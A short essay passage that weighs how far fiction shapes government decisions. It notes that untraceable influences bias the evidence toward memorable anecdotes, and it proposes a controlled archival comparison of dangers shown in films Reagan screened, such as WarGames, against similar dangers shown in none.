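Some influence must also go unrecorded. Harms thinks most of fiction's effect comes from many small nudges that nobody could trace. A president might ask a slightly sharper question about computers because of a film he saw years earlier, and neither he nor his staff would know why. So we can't conclude that fiction matters only in the few cases people remember. But we can't use untraceable nudges as evidence of its influence either, since the historical record would look the same without them.

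People remember the cases that make good anecdotes. Officials enjoy telling them because they make a president seem human, and journalists enjoy repeating them. An order that came out of two cabinet meetings and a long consultation makes a duller story, even when the meetings influenced the order far more than a film did.

A fairer estimate would start with the screenings instead of the decisions. Researchers could ask people who don't know the later history to pick out every film on the Reagan Library's list about a danger the government could address. They would then search the archives for decisions on each danger in the two years after its screening, and compare these with decisions on similar dangers that hadn't featured in any film Reagan saw. If the two groups received about the same attention, *WarGames* would look like an exception or a coincidence.
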